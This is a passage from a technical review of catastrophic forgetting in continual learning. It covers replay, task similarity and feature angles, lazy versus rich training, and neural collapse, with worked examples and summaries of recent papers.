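The 130° limit depends on the signal strengths. A weak new feature needs larger weights to produce the same output, and larger weights do more damage. The limit is about 115° if the new feature is half as strong as the old one, and about 144° if it is twice as strong.

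At 180°, both tasks have the same feature with opposite labels. No weights can solve both tasks, and full replay with equal strengths drives both outputs to zero.

Memorized noise makes replay less effective when the task features are opposed. Suppose the memorized noise adds 3 to the output for every stored example. The network then fits these examples even when the old feature is weak, so the replayed term cannot exceed 0.02. The subtracted term starts at 0.17, so the old feature shrinks much more before the two terms balance. When the overlap is non-negative, memorized noise only slows the old feature's growth.

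### Benign and harmful angles

Wan and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network that learns tasks in sequence. Its neurons use a polynomial ReLU (positive inputs raised to a power), and the data again contain a signal and noise. Forgetting is benign when the angle between the tasks' signals is acute or slightly obtuse, and harmful when it is more obtuse. Replay widens the range of angles at which forgetting is benign.

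The term "benign forgetting" is presumably modeled on benign overfitting, in which a network memorizes noise but still classifies new examples well. The 120° row of the table would be an example of benign forgetting, since without replay the old output falls by about two thirds but keeps the right sign. The 130° limit comes from the two-neuron example, not from the paper's theorems.

Wan and colleagues also used the theory to develop mid-angle sampling, a rule for filling the buffer. It stores examples at a moderate angle to the prototype, a vector that represents the typical example. They report that experiments on synthetic and real data confirm the theory, and that replay reduces forgetting more with this rule.

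The growth equation suggests one reason this could work. Suppose the prototype points along the feature, and every example has length 1. An example at angle φ to the prototype then has a signal strength of cos φ and strengthens the feature in proportion to ℓ·cos³φ. The table gives this value for a learned feature with Γ = 1.5. This argument is not from their paper either.

| Angle to the prototype | cos³φ | ℓ | Product |
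|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.033 |
| 30° | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| 45° | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| 60° | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| 75° | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.008 |

Examples close to the prototype have little effect because the network is already confident about them, while examples far from it contain little of the feature. The best angle here is about 44°, where an example contributes 2.5 times as much as one at the prototype. Before the network has learned the feature, ℓ is about 1/2 for every example, so those closest to the prototype contribute most. By this reasoning, mid-angle examples are good for keeping a feature but not for learning it.

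Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that the best images to store are those learned at medium speed. That result fits this pattern, although they measured learning speed and not angles.

### Features that appear in new data but do not predict the label

An image class usually has more than one feature, as cars have wheels and headlights, and later tasks may affect each one differently. In *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and Liu (2025) study this using a multi-view data model. They analyze how the features develop as the network learns one task after another, and support the theory with simulated and real data.

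Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a simpler model to work out which features are at risk without replay. Each feature i has a vector φ_i in a hidden layer, and a vector w, called a probe, reads the layer to predict the label. When the network trains on a new task with squared error, the average change in a feature's vector is

Δφ_i = −η(Σ_j γ_j Σ_ij − β_i)·w

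Here γ_j is the inner product of the probe with feature j, Σ_ij measures how often and how strongly features i and j occur together, and β_i measures how well feature i predicts the new label. Suppose only one feature is active, with Σ_ii = 1, and the new task's probe starts with γ_i = 1. The expression in parentheses then has these values:

| The feature in the new task | β_i | Value in parentheses |
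|---|---|---|
| Predicts the same label | 1 | 0 |
| Does not predict the label | 0 | 1 |
| Predicts the opposite label | −1 | 2 |

If the feature is absent from the new task, both Σ_ii and β_i are zero and its vector does not change, unless weight decay makes it fade. Masip and colleagues therefore call completely separate features the best case for avoiding forgetting, and shared features with conflicting labels the worst. They also point out that the new task's loss does not reward preserving a feature that is present in the new data but uninformative.

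Suppose that in the two-layer model, wheels appear at full strength in the new task but are uninformative, pointing to the wrong label in half the examples. Those examples have a larger ℓ than the others, so the net effect is to weaken the wheel feature. If the new task has no other useful feature, the output under full replay settles at ln 3 ≈ 1.1, below its old value of 3.4. This output corresponds to 75% confidence, which matches how often wheels give the right label overall (all the old examples and half the new ones).

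So the network still classifies old examples correctly, but with less confidence. If the new task does have another useful feature, the network can learn that one instead. As the network fits the new examples, they stop weakening the wheel feature, and replay can rebuild it.

### Why theories disagree about similar tasks

Researchers have reached contradictory conclusions about whether similar tasks cause more forgetting. In Ding and colleagues' simulation, forgetting occurred when features were almost at right angles. Masip and colleagues find that separate features are safe from forgetting. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) conclude that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the labels.

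Doan and colleagues analyze lazy training, in which hidden features barely change. The network's output is then approximately linear in its weights, and each input x has a fixed feature vector φ(x), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The inner products of these vectors form the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

To compare two tasks, they find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans each task's gradient vectors. If these are the columns of V_old and V_new, the NTK overlap matrix is

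O = V_oldᵀ V_new

Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles, which measure how closely the two sets of directions line up. They define forgetting as the total squared change in the network's outputs on the old task. With one new task, it is at most

σ² · cos²θ · ‖Mỹ‖²

where σ measures the spread of the old data along their main direction, θ is the smallest principal angle and ỹ is the residual, meaning the new labels minus the network's current predictions for them. The matrix M converts this residual into a change in the weights. If the residual stays the same, closer alignment raises the limit on forgetting. But the residual usually depends on the alignment too.

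This is easiest to see with one example per task. Suppose the old example is a unit vector with target 1, and training from zero weights has fitted it exactly. The new example is a unit vector at angle θ to the old one, with target t. Let c = cos θ. Before training on the new example, the network's output for it is already c, so the residual is t − c. Training removes this residual and changes the old output by c(t − c). The forgetting is therefore

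c²(t − c)²

The result depends on how t is chosen. The table gives the forgetting under three rules.

| Angle | Shared solution | Random target, 1 or −1 (average) | Target always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| 180° | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the first rule, a single set of weights fits both tasks exactly, and it differs from the old solution by a perpendicular vector of length 1. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) make a similar assumption in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* and find that forgetting after one pass through two tasks is worst at intermediate angles. The two-weight network from earlier is an example, since its two inputs are 45° apart. Evron and colleagues attribute the conflict with Doan and colleagues to a loose upper bound, which does not reflect that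 closer alignment also makes the residual smaller when tasks share a solution.

With random targets, an old solution does not reliably predict the new label, so the residual stays large even when the inputs are nearly the same. Forgetting then increases with alignment, as Doan and colleagues conclude. If both targets are 1, acute angles cause little forgetting, while large obtuse angles cause a lot. This resembles Wan and colleagues' result, although their network is not linear.

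This linear example has no noise, so no rule produces forgetting at 90°. In Ding and colleagues' model, the risk at 90° comes only from memorized noise. Wan and colleagues' benign range also appears to include 90°, which is consistent with this if the old signal is strong enough. At 90°, replay has to keep an old feature stronger than the noise. At obtuse angles, it also has to offset what the new task subtracts from that feature.

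### Experiments on similarity

In experiments, neural networks often forget the most when tasks are moderately similar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) trained a small two-layer network to distinguish T-shirts from high heels. The second task blended the images and labels of the first with those of another task, distinguishing long-sleeved shirts from trainers. The network forgot the most when the blend was about half and half. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) had found the same pattern in three kinds of deep image network on CIFAR-10.

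These experiments blend labels along with images, which makes them closer to the shared-solution case than to the random one. When the second task is nearly identical to the first, its labels are nearly identical too, so the network has little to learn.

This pattern can depend on model size. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that forgetting in linear regression peaks at intermediate task similarity when the model has enough spare parameters. It also reproduces the joint effect of similarity and model size in a neural network trained on images with shuffled pixels.

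The effect of similarity between two tasks on forgetting also depends on the other tasks in the sequence. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) measures similarity by the distance between the tasks' best weights in a linear model. With two tasks, greater similarity reduces forgetting. With four tasks, where the first two use the same features and the last two use unrelated ones, making the first two less similar can reduce forgetting. However, the overall error on new examples always falls as tasks become more similar, so less forgetting does not always mean a better model.

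Doan and colleagues tested their theory on 15 tasks of rotated digits. They found that accuracy on the first task dropped less when the largest singular value of the overlap matrix for the first and last tasks was smaller. But they used the same pair of tasks throughout, so the differences presumably came from the training methods. The result supports methods that remove the overlap from the updates more than it supports the claim that similar tasks cause more forgetting.

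One such method is orthogonal gradient descent, which stores gradient vectors from old examples and removes their directions from each new update. Doan and colleagues' version stores only the main directions of these gradients. It reduced average forgetting from 22.7 points to 5.4 on Split CIFAR and from 29.6 to 11.7 on rotated digits, where A-GEM did slightly better at 9.9.

The stored gradients are useful only while they stay accurate. Doan and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed during training. On Split CIFAR, it stopped changing after the first task, but on the digit datasets it kept changing as the network learned more tasks. A-GEM recomputes its gradients from stored examples, which may explain its advantage on rotated digits.

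Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use the same kind of kernel to predict, before any training on the new task, how outputs on the old task will change. The prediction is exact up to rounding error when only a linear output layer is trained on frozen features, but not when the hidden layers also change.

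## How far the features move during training

The previous section's kernel analyses assume lazy training, in which features hardly move. The signal-noise model is a case of rich training, in which a neuron's response to a feature can grow to many times its starting size. The difference matters for forgetting because new tasks can do little to overwrite features in lazy training, but those features also adapt less to new tasks.

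### What makes training lazy

Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately linear in the weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x, θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The right-hand side is the linearized network, in which each input keeps the gradient vector it had at the start. Every network follows its linearized version for the first few steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training "lazy" when the network stays close to its linearized version until training stops. In rich training, the hidden features adapt to the data, so the gradient vectors change substantially.

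The scale of the output largely determines which of the two occurs. Suppose a network has one weight w and outputs s(w² − 1), where s is a fixed multiplier. It starts at w = 1 with an output of 0, and the target is 1. If s = 1, the weight has to rise to 1.41, and the slope of the output rises by 41%. If s = 100, the weight only has to rise to 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%. Both networks fit the example, but the second one's training is almost exactly linear.

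For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general condition. Training is lazy if

‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

where y is the target, Df the slope of the output and D²f its curvature. In the one-weight network this quantity is 1/(2s), so a larger multiplier makes training lazier.

Wide networks are often lazy for the same reason, but they do not have to be. In a two-layer network with R neurons, multiplying the sum of their outputs by 1/√R leads to lazy training as R grows, while multiplying it by 1/R keeps training rich. Lazy training usually reduces accuracy. When Chizat and colleagues made standard image networks lazy, the networks did no better than some classical linear methods.

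A lazy version of the signal-noise model shows one reason for this (the calculation is not from their paper). The squares in the growth equations stay at their starting values, so an early lead no longer grows. The feature then contributes more than memorized noise to the outputs on training examples only if n·SNR⁶, rather than n·SNR³, is above about 1. With 100 examples, the required SNR rises from 0.22 to 0.46.

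Lazy training preserves a network's features but not necessarily its outputs. The two-weight network from the first section is linear in its weights, so its training is perfectly lazy, yet it loses half of its old output without replay.

### Width, feature learning and forgetting

Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2022 that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and colleagues reported a year later that this benefit disappears with longer training. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), Graldi, Breccia and colleagues attribute these conflicting results to differences in how far the features move during training.

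They divide the network's output by a factor γ and multiply the learning rate by γ², which keeps the speed of learning roughly constant. (1/γ plays the role of s above.) The training-induced change in each neuron's input is then proportional to γ/√R, where R is the width. They compare two choices of γ:

| Scaling | γ | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 1 | Proportional to 1/√R |
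| Maximal update | γ₀√R | Proportional to γ₀ at any width |

Under neural tangent scaling, which is equivalent to the default in PyTorch, wider networks are lazier. Under maximal update scaling, γ₀ sets the amount of feature learning, from lazy as γ₀ approaches 0 to rich at γ₀ = 1. In the experiments, the two scalings are set to match at a width of 64 when γ₀ = 1. By the formula in the table, the features of a network of width 4,096 under neural tangent scaling therefore move about an eighth as much as those of a network of width 64, as if γ₀ were 0.125.

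The main test used Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each and a separate head for each task. Graldi and colleagues measured forgetting as a share of the earlier accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25% forgetting. Wider networks forgot less under neural tangent scaling, but not under maximal update scaling with γ₀ = 1. Longer training also moved the features further and increased forgetting, which explains why Wenger and colleagues saw the benefit of width disappear.

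When Graldi and colleagues varied γ₀ directly, the features changed little until γ₀ reached a threshold, then changed much more. Forgetting followed almost the same curve. Part of this sharp transition may come from the learning rate, which rises with the square of γ₀. They suggest that it may have been larger than optimal at high γ₀. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of feature learning from that of an excessive learning rate.

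When γ₀ is very small, the network learns each new task less well. Average error over all tasks was lowest at γ₀ ≈ 0.1 at every width, so an engineer could find this value with a small network and use it in a large one. When the network trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning always reduced the error.

### Forgetting at infinite width

Graldi and colleagues also derived equations for an infinitely wide two-layer network with any amount of feature learning. Each neuron's input starts at a random value, and training adds a term proportional to γ₀. If γ₀ is zero, the hidden layer never changes. Let e_i be the error on old example i (target minus output), e_j the error on new example j, and K_ij the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs. While the network trains on the new task, the old task's loss changes at the rate

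dL_old/dt = −Σ e_i K_ij e_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of old and new examples. This is the inner product of the two tasks' loss gradients, written out example by example. In lazy training, K_ij is fixed from the start. In rich training, it changes along with the features, so two tasks that did not interfere at first can begin to interfere later.

The computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of examples, so the simulations used only 30 handwritten digits and two tasks, the second with its pixels shuffled. As the width of real networks increased, their forgetting approached the simulated values, and the best γ₀ was again about 0.1.

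### When more feature learning helps

The best amount of feature learning depends on how similar the tasks are. In one experiment, the tasks shuffled only the central part of each digit image. When this part was smaller, γ₀ could be higher before forgetting increased sharply, and the best γ₀ was closer to 1.

In a second experiment, Graldi and colleagues divided TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, into tasks with different numbers of classes. They expected tasks with more classes to be more alike, because each covers a wider variety of images. With five tasks of 40 classes each, forgetting rose with γ₀ and then fell, and γ₀ = 1 gave the best average accuracy. The features moved a lot during the first task, but above a certain γ₀ they hardly moved during later tasks. Apparently the network had already learned features in the first task that were useful for the later ones. Greater width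 reduced forgetting here too.

Tasks with more classes also contain more images, so the second experiment does not isolate the effect of similarity. But the two results together suggest that rich training causes forgetting mainly when new tasks need different features. If the old features already suit the new task, they should move little, however large γ₀ is.

### A bound for lazy networks

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on how much a lazy network can forget. Their network has two layers, and each neuron squares its input. Each task has four clusters of points in an XOR pattern. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin have label +1, and two along a perpendicular direction have label −1, so no straight line can separate the labels. Different tasks use perpendicular directions, so their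 feature overlap is zero.

Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), and stops before yf exceeds 1. The gradient therefore does not fade as the network fits the data. In the limit of infinite width, training on a later task changes the output for an old example x by

ηT · (average of y_j⟨x, x_j⟩² over the new examples)

where η is the learning rate and T the number of steps per task. Both labels are equally common and the clusters are perpendicular to the old ones, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. What remains is the forgetting. After m tasks, the training loss on task k has changed by at most about

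ηT√(m−k)/(d√n) + ηT√(m−k)/(d²·polylog d) + η²T²m²/√R

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input dimensions, n the number of examples in each later task, R the number of neurons, and polylog d a power of log d.

The first term comes from imperfect cancellation in a finite sample, and four times as much new data halves it. The second remains even with unlimited data, because noise gives each old example a small component along the new clusters' directions. In both terms, the errors from different tasks partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of later tasks. The third term accounts for the network's finite width, which keeps it from being perfectly lazy.

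Shorter training reduces all three terms, but the network needs ηT to be about d² to learn a task. The first term then becomes d√((m−k)/n), so n must be well above d²m for this term to be small. The third becomes d⁴m²/√R, so R must be around d⁸m⁴. For three tasks in 50 dimensions, with constants set to one, these thresholds are 7,500 examples per task and about 3,000 trillion neurons. Taheri and colleagues saw the same trends in experiments with only 1,000 neurons, so the required width probably comes from the proof method.

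Unexpectedly, more data for an unrelated new task reduces forgetting of the old one. Experiments confirmed this on XOR data and on handwritten digits, where the first task had 50 images and only the second task's data increased. The result held less well in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. In the larger of two versions, more data helped up to about 250 examples and then made forgetting worse.

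On new examples of the old task, the loss can also rise because the network generalizes less well. If the network is wide enough, Taheri and colleagues bound this extra loss by about ηT/n, where n is now the number of examples in the old task.

They also prove that, in a lazy network, penalizing the squared distance from the previous task's weights has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. For example, if the learning rate times the penalty strength is 0.01, 200 steps with the penalty move the weights as far as 87 steps without it. Shorter training would therefore give the same protection as the penalty.

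### When tasks share an output and when they do not

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) use statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with many parts, in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*. They calculate averages over all the weights that fit the new task, favoring those close to the old weights, instead of following gradient steps.

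For a very wide network with one output shared by two tasks, a simplified version of the theory treats the hidden features as fixed. Forgetting, measured as squared error on the old examples, is then

2 · (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

The first quantity measures how much the tasks rely on feature directions that occur in both datasets. The second measures how far they use those directions in the same way. If each task has one example and both targets are 1, the formula reproduces the linear example from the previous section:

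| Angle between examples | Relevant-feature similarity | Rule similarity | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.375 | 0.354 | 0.04 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.375 | −0.354 | 1.46 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 4 |

In the rows for 45° and 135°, the relevant-feature similarity is the same but the amount of forgetting is very different. Shan and colleagues tested their formula on tasks built from CIFAR-100 images, varying how many images the tasks shared and how many labels changed. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, while the overlap of the inputs alone did not. Measures such as the NTK overlap matrix are limited in the same way because they ignore the labels.

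They also found that deeper networks forgot less after one new task, because the tasks' relevant features overlapped less, but depth made little difference over long sequences of tasks. Graldi and colleagues found that deeper networks forgot more under both of their standard scalings, but the deeper networks' features also moved further. When they corrected for this, depth did not affect forgetting.

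With a separate output head for each task, the result depends on the number of training examples per neuron. Shan and colleagues analyze two tasks and one hidden layer, again with the smallest weight changes that fit the new data. They find three cases:

- With less than one example per neuron, the new head can fit the new task by itself. The hidden features stay fixed and the network forgets nothing.
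- With somewhat more data, the hidden weights have to change, but they change in ways that do not affect the old head. The network still forgets nothing, but it fails completely on unseen examples of the new task.
- Above a second threshold, the network partly forgets the old task and learns the new one properly.

The second threshold is 1/q² examples per neuron, where q measures the overall similarity of the tasks, so it rises from 1.4 at q = 0.84 to 3.7 at q = 0.52. If q is negative, the network never reaches the third case. So when the tasks are dissimilar, keeping weight changes as small as possible can prevent forgetting while also preventing the network from learning anything useful about the new task.

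### What replay might change

None of these three analyses includes replay. Graldi and colleagues leave it to future work, and the other two train only on the newest task's data. Adding full replay to Graldi and colleagues' forgetting equation gives the replay term from the earlier single-step formula. This term pushes the old loss down in both lazy and rich training. In lazy training, the gradient vectors are fixed and replay works much as it does in the two-weight network.

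Replay should have a stronger effect in rich training, because the replayed term in the growth equation for Γ is proportional to Γ², which barely changes in lazy training. If a feature's Γ grows tenfold in rich training, its replayed term becomes 100 times as large for the same ℓ, so replay should repair damage to that feature faster. The same amplification applies to noise, so replay could also strengthen memorized examples faster.

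With full replay, the last session trains on all tasks together, and Graldi and colleagues found that more feature learning always helped in that case. The best γ₀ with full replay should therefore be closer to 1 than to 0.1, though this prediction is untested.

Replay may also limit how far the features move. In the growth equation, the newest task's contribution shrinks as 1/m. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. A large buffer reduced forgetting, but the network reused more of its existing neurons and learned new tasks less well. With this much replay, a higher γ₀ might help the network learn new features without losing the old ones.

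## Why a small buffer preserves features but not the output layer

Accuracy on an old task can fall because the hidden layers no longer separate its classes, or because the output layer misclassifies features that still separate them. Feature-level forgetting, also called deep forgetting, is the loss of the hidden-layer information that separates old classes. Classifier-level forgetting, also called shallow forgetting, is the loss of accuracy at the network's output, whatever the cause.

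Researchers measure feature-level forgetting with a linear probe. They freeze the hidden layers, train a new linear classifier on the features of old-task examples, and test it on held-out examples from the same task. Feature-level forgetting is the drop in probe accuracy since the network learned the task. A probe needs labeled data from the old task, usually all of it, so it can't replace storing data.

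### What probes recover after forgetting

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports an early test of this kind. Three kinds of image network learned five classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other five, with a separate head for each task and no replay. The table gives percent accuracy on the first task.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
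| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| New linear classifier on the hidden layers | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| The same on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The new classifier recovers most of the loss, and the last row shows that a large set of random features is not enough to do this. But this classifier took input from every hidden layer, whereas most later probes use only the last one. It relied more on the early layers once the network had forgotten, which suggests that the later layers had lost information. Resetting the highest hidden layers to their old weights also restored much of the accuracy on the first task. These layers changed less with replay, and less still as the share of replayed data grew.

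Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that such results make features look more durable than they are. A network can classify a task's images fairly well by probe before it has trained on that task, because other tasks have already taught it useful features. They therefore divide the loss by what training on the task had added:

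relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose probe accuracy is 60% before a task, 85% just after it and 65% later. The 20-point loss is 80% of the 25-point gain. In an experiment without replay on 19 five-class tasks of MiniImageNet photographs, the features lost nearly all of their gain within a few tasks, as the output did. The only exceptions were the first few tasks.

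To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the first network trained on that task, its probe accuracy on the task was 12 to 23 points higher than the second network's. By the end of the sequence, the gap was at most 2.3 points for each of the nine tasks they report. Most of the apparent memory of an early task was therefore information that the network could have learned from the other tasks.

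They also tested replay with 20 stored images per class. It reduced relative forgetting, but except on the first task, the features still lost at least as large a share of their gain as the output did. In the leave-one-out test, they found little information specific to the old task. Replay did not improve the features for unseen classes either. Over the whole sequence, probe accuracy on a task the network never trained on rose by 24.7 points with replay and 24.9 without it. Joining the features of copies of the network saved after every task raised it by 36.5 points, so forgetting did make the features less useful for that task.

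### How much old data each level needs

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Shallow and Deep Forgetting in Replay with Neural Collapse*, measured both levels of forgetting as they enlarged the buffer. They split each dataset into ten tasks:

| Images | Network | Starting weights | Passes over the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Random | 200 |
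| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | Pre-trained on ImageNet | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | Random | 200 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | ResNet-50 | Pre-trained on ImageNet | 80 |

The buffer held the same percentage of each old task's data, ranging from 0% to 100%. On CIFAR-100, a 1% buffer holds five images per class and a 5% buffer holds 25. Every batch contained equal numbers of examples from each task. The probe was a logistic regression trained on the features of the full dataset.

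Small buffers greatly reduced feature-level forgetting, while classifier-level forgetting fell slowly as the buffer grew. The gap between the two closed only near full replay. It was large when all tasks shared one head and much smaller when each task had its own. Three other replay methods showed a similar gap. The pre-trained networks had almost no feature-level forgetting at any buffer size, so replay had little to prevent.

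One variant shows how large the gap can be. Lanzillotta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, gave the network a 5% buffer, and squeezed its last hidden layer down to ten numbers. Forgetting is in percentage points:

| Setting | Classifier-level | Feature-level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

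The features degraded considerably even with 25 stored images per class, so "preserves" is a relative term. The losses are probably larger than in the main experiments because the layer is narrow.

Two aspects of the measurement widen the gap. The probe trains on all the old data, while the network's output layer trains on only the old examples in the buffer, so some difference is inevitable. In the class-incremental setting, the number of classes the network must choose among also grows from 25 to 100 during training, so its accuracy would drop even if it forgot nothing. If the probe had to choose among all 100 classes from the start, as the description of the method suggests, its score would not include this drop. Hess and colleagues avoided this problem by always testing within a single task. It also does not affect the domain-incremental gap of 11 points, because the number of labels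 stays the same.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hess and colleagues used a separate head for each task in their tests, and Lanzillotta and colleagues also find only a small gap in that setting. But Lanzillotta and colleagues did not run the leave-one-out test, so part of the old information their probes found may have come from other tasks.

### Neural collapse

To explain the gap, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a pattern called neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears in the last hidden layer when training continues after the network fits its data, and it has three main parts:

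- The features of all training examples in a class gather at one point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all the class means, these points are equally far out and as widely spaced as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and 96° for ten.
- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its mean.

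The K class means span a space of K − 1 dimensions, here called the active space. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so with ten classes, the active space has nine dimensions out of 512. The output weights also lie in the active space, so the output layer responds only to the part of a feature vector inside it.

Lanzillotta and colleagues observed neural collapse in all three continual learning settings. With one head and balanced replay, the collapse covers all the classes in the training data, both the new ones and those stored in the buffer. With separate heads, each task's classes collapse into their own symmetric arrangement, but the arrangements of different tasks have no fixed relation.

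Collapse concerns only the examples in training. Old examples outside the buffer can be somewhere else entirely, and forgetting depends on those.

### Where old classes go without replay

The theory starts from the hypothesis that a network treats forgotten classes like classes it has never seen. For an unseen class, the average feature vector is at right angles to the active space, so on average the output layer favors no class. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this on three datasets by projecting the class means of old tasks onto the active space. Without replay, the projections fell sharply to almost zero soon after a task switch. The projections of future tasks were also almost zero. The leave-one-out test also supports the hypothesis, since a forgotten task ended up hardly any different from one that the network had skipped.

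An old class can still differ from other old classes outside the active space, and a probe can use that difference. What happens to it depends on weight decay. Let η be the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay (not the replay share here), and s the number of steps since the collapse. Then

q = (1 − ηλ)^s

is the fraction of the outside part that remains. Let β be the squared length of a class mean in the active space. Theorem 1 gives the features of an old class:

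mean = q · (mean outside the active space at the time of collapse)

variance ~ β + q²

where ~ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The β in the variance comes from old examples that still scatter inside the active space, although their average there is zero.

To measure how well two classes separate, Lanzillotta and colleagues use

separability ratio = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂) is the total variance of both classes, added up over all directions. They call this the signal-to-noise ratio, but it is not the SNR of the two-layer model. Theorem 2 says that for two old classes without replay,

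separability ratio ~ q² / (q² + β)

Weight decay thus shrinks q, which erases the difference between old classes, but it also limits β, which reduces the scatter that hides this difference.

The erasure is slow enough that the theorem's limit of zero is far away in practice. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, and one task took about 15,600 steps. At these settings q is still 0.86 after a whole task and takes about 69,000 steps to fall to 0.5. If β is 1, the ratio falls only from 0.50 to 0.42 during the task.

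The proof also has weak points. It shows that a weight change affecting only the outside directions would not alter the training loss, but gradient steps may still move features in those directions, because the same hidden weights produce both parts of the feature vector. The proof covers only training examples, whereas the theorem concerns old examples. It also treats the features as linear in the weights, but in a plain ReLU network with many layers, shrinking every weight by 1% shrinks the features by much more than 1%. The normalization layers in a ResNet cancel much of this effect.

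One experiment casts doubt on how much β matters. When new classes added output units, β grew from task to task, apparently because new output weights start out smaller than trained ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues scaled the new weights up to match the trained ones, and β stopped growing. According to Theorem 2, this should have reduced forgetting, but it had a negligible effect on forgetting and accuracy.

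### Why replay keeps the ratio above zero

Full replay leaves an old class collapsed inside the active space, and no replay leaves its mean outside. Lanzillotta and colleagues assume that a partial buffer gives something in between:

features of an old class = π · (collapsed features) + (1 − π) · (features of an unseen class)

The retained share π is 0 without a buffer and 1 with full replay, and rises with buffer size in between. Theorem 3 follows from this assumption:

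separability ratio ~ (r²β + q²) / (r²δ + β + q²), where r = π/(1 − π)

Here δ is the scatter that remains around the collapsed class means, and it approaches zero during training. As q and δ vanish, β cancels and the ratio approaches r². So if π is above zero, the ratio never falls to zero, however long the network trains, because replay keeps part of the difference between old classes inside the active space. That part grows with β, while the part outside only decays.

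The table gives the ratio with β = 1, δ = 0 and all constants set to one. The second column uses the value of q after one task on CIFAR-100. The last column checks the assumption, as explained below.

| Retained share π | After one task | In the limit | In the limit, true mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
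| 0.8 | 9.7 | 16 | 1.8 |

Features with a ratio above zero can still be useless for telling two classes apart. If the features are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a ratio of 0.003 guarantees an accuracy of only about 51.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A ratio of 1 guarantees 76%. The actual accuracy can be much higher, because the ratio counts scatter in every direction, including scatter that does not make the classes overlap. For example, if two class means are 2 apart and each class has a variance of 0.1 along the line between the means and 10 perpendicular to it, the ratio is only 0.2, but a linear classifier makes almost no mistakes.

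The retained share also doesn't have to equal the share of stored data. If a 5% buffer gave a π of 0.05, replay would make no visible difference after one task. The theory can explain why small buffers help so much only if π rises steeply with the first few stored examples, but it does not derive this rise.

### Testing the mixture assumption

Lanzillotta and colleagues call their assumption a mixture, but their formulas describe a weighted sum. In a mixture, a share π of old images would have collapsed features and the rest would have features like those of unseen images, whereas in a weighted sum every old image is partly pulled toward its class mean. The means are the same, but the variances differ. The proof multiplies the two variances by π² and (1 − π)², which is correct for a sum of independent parts. A mixture would use π and 1 − π, and would add variance for the distance between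 the two groups' means.

With a true mixture, the limiting ratio is about π²/(1 − π²) instead of π²/(1 − π)². The difference is small when π is small, but it makes large buffers look much less effective (see the last column of the table). The main conclusion holds either way because the ratio stays above zero.

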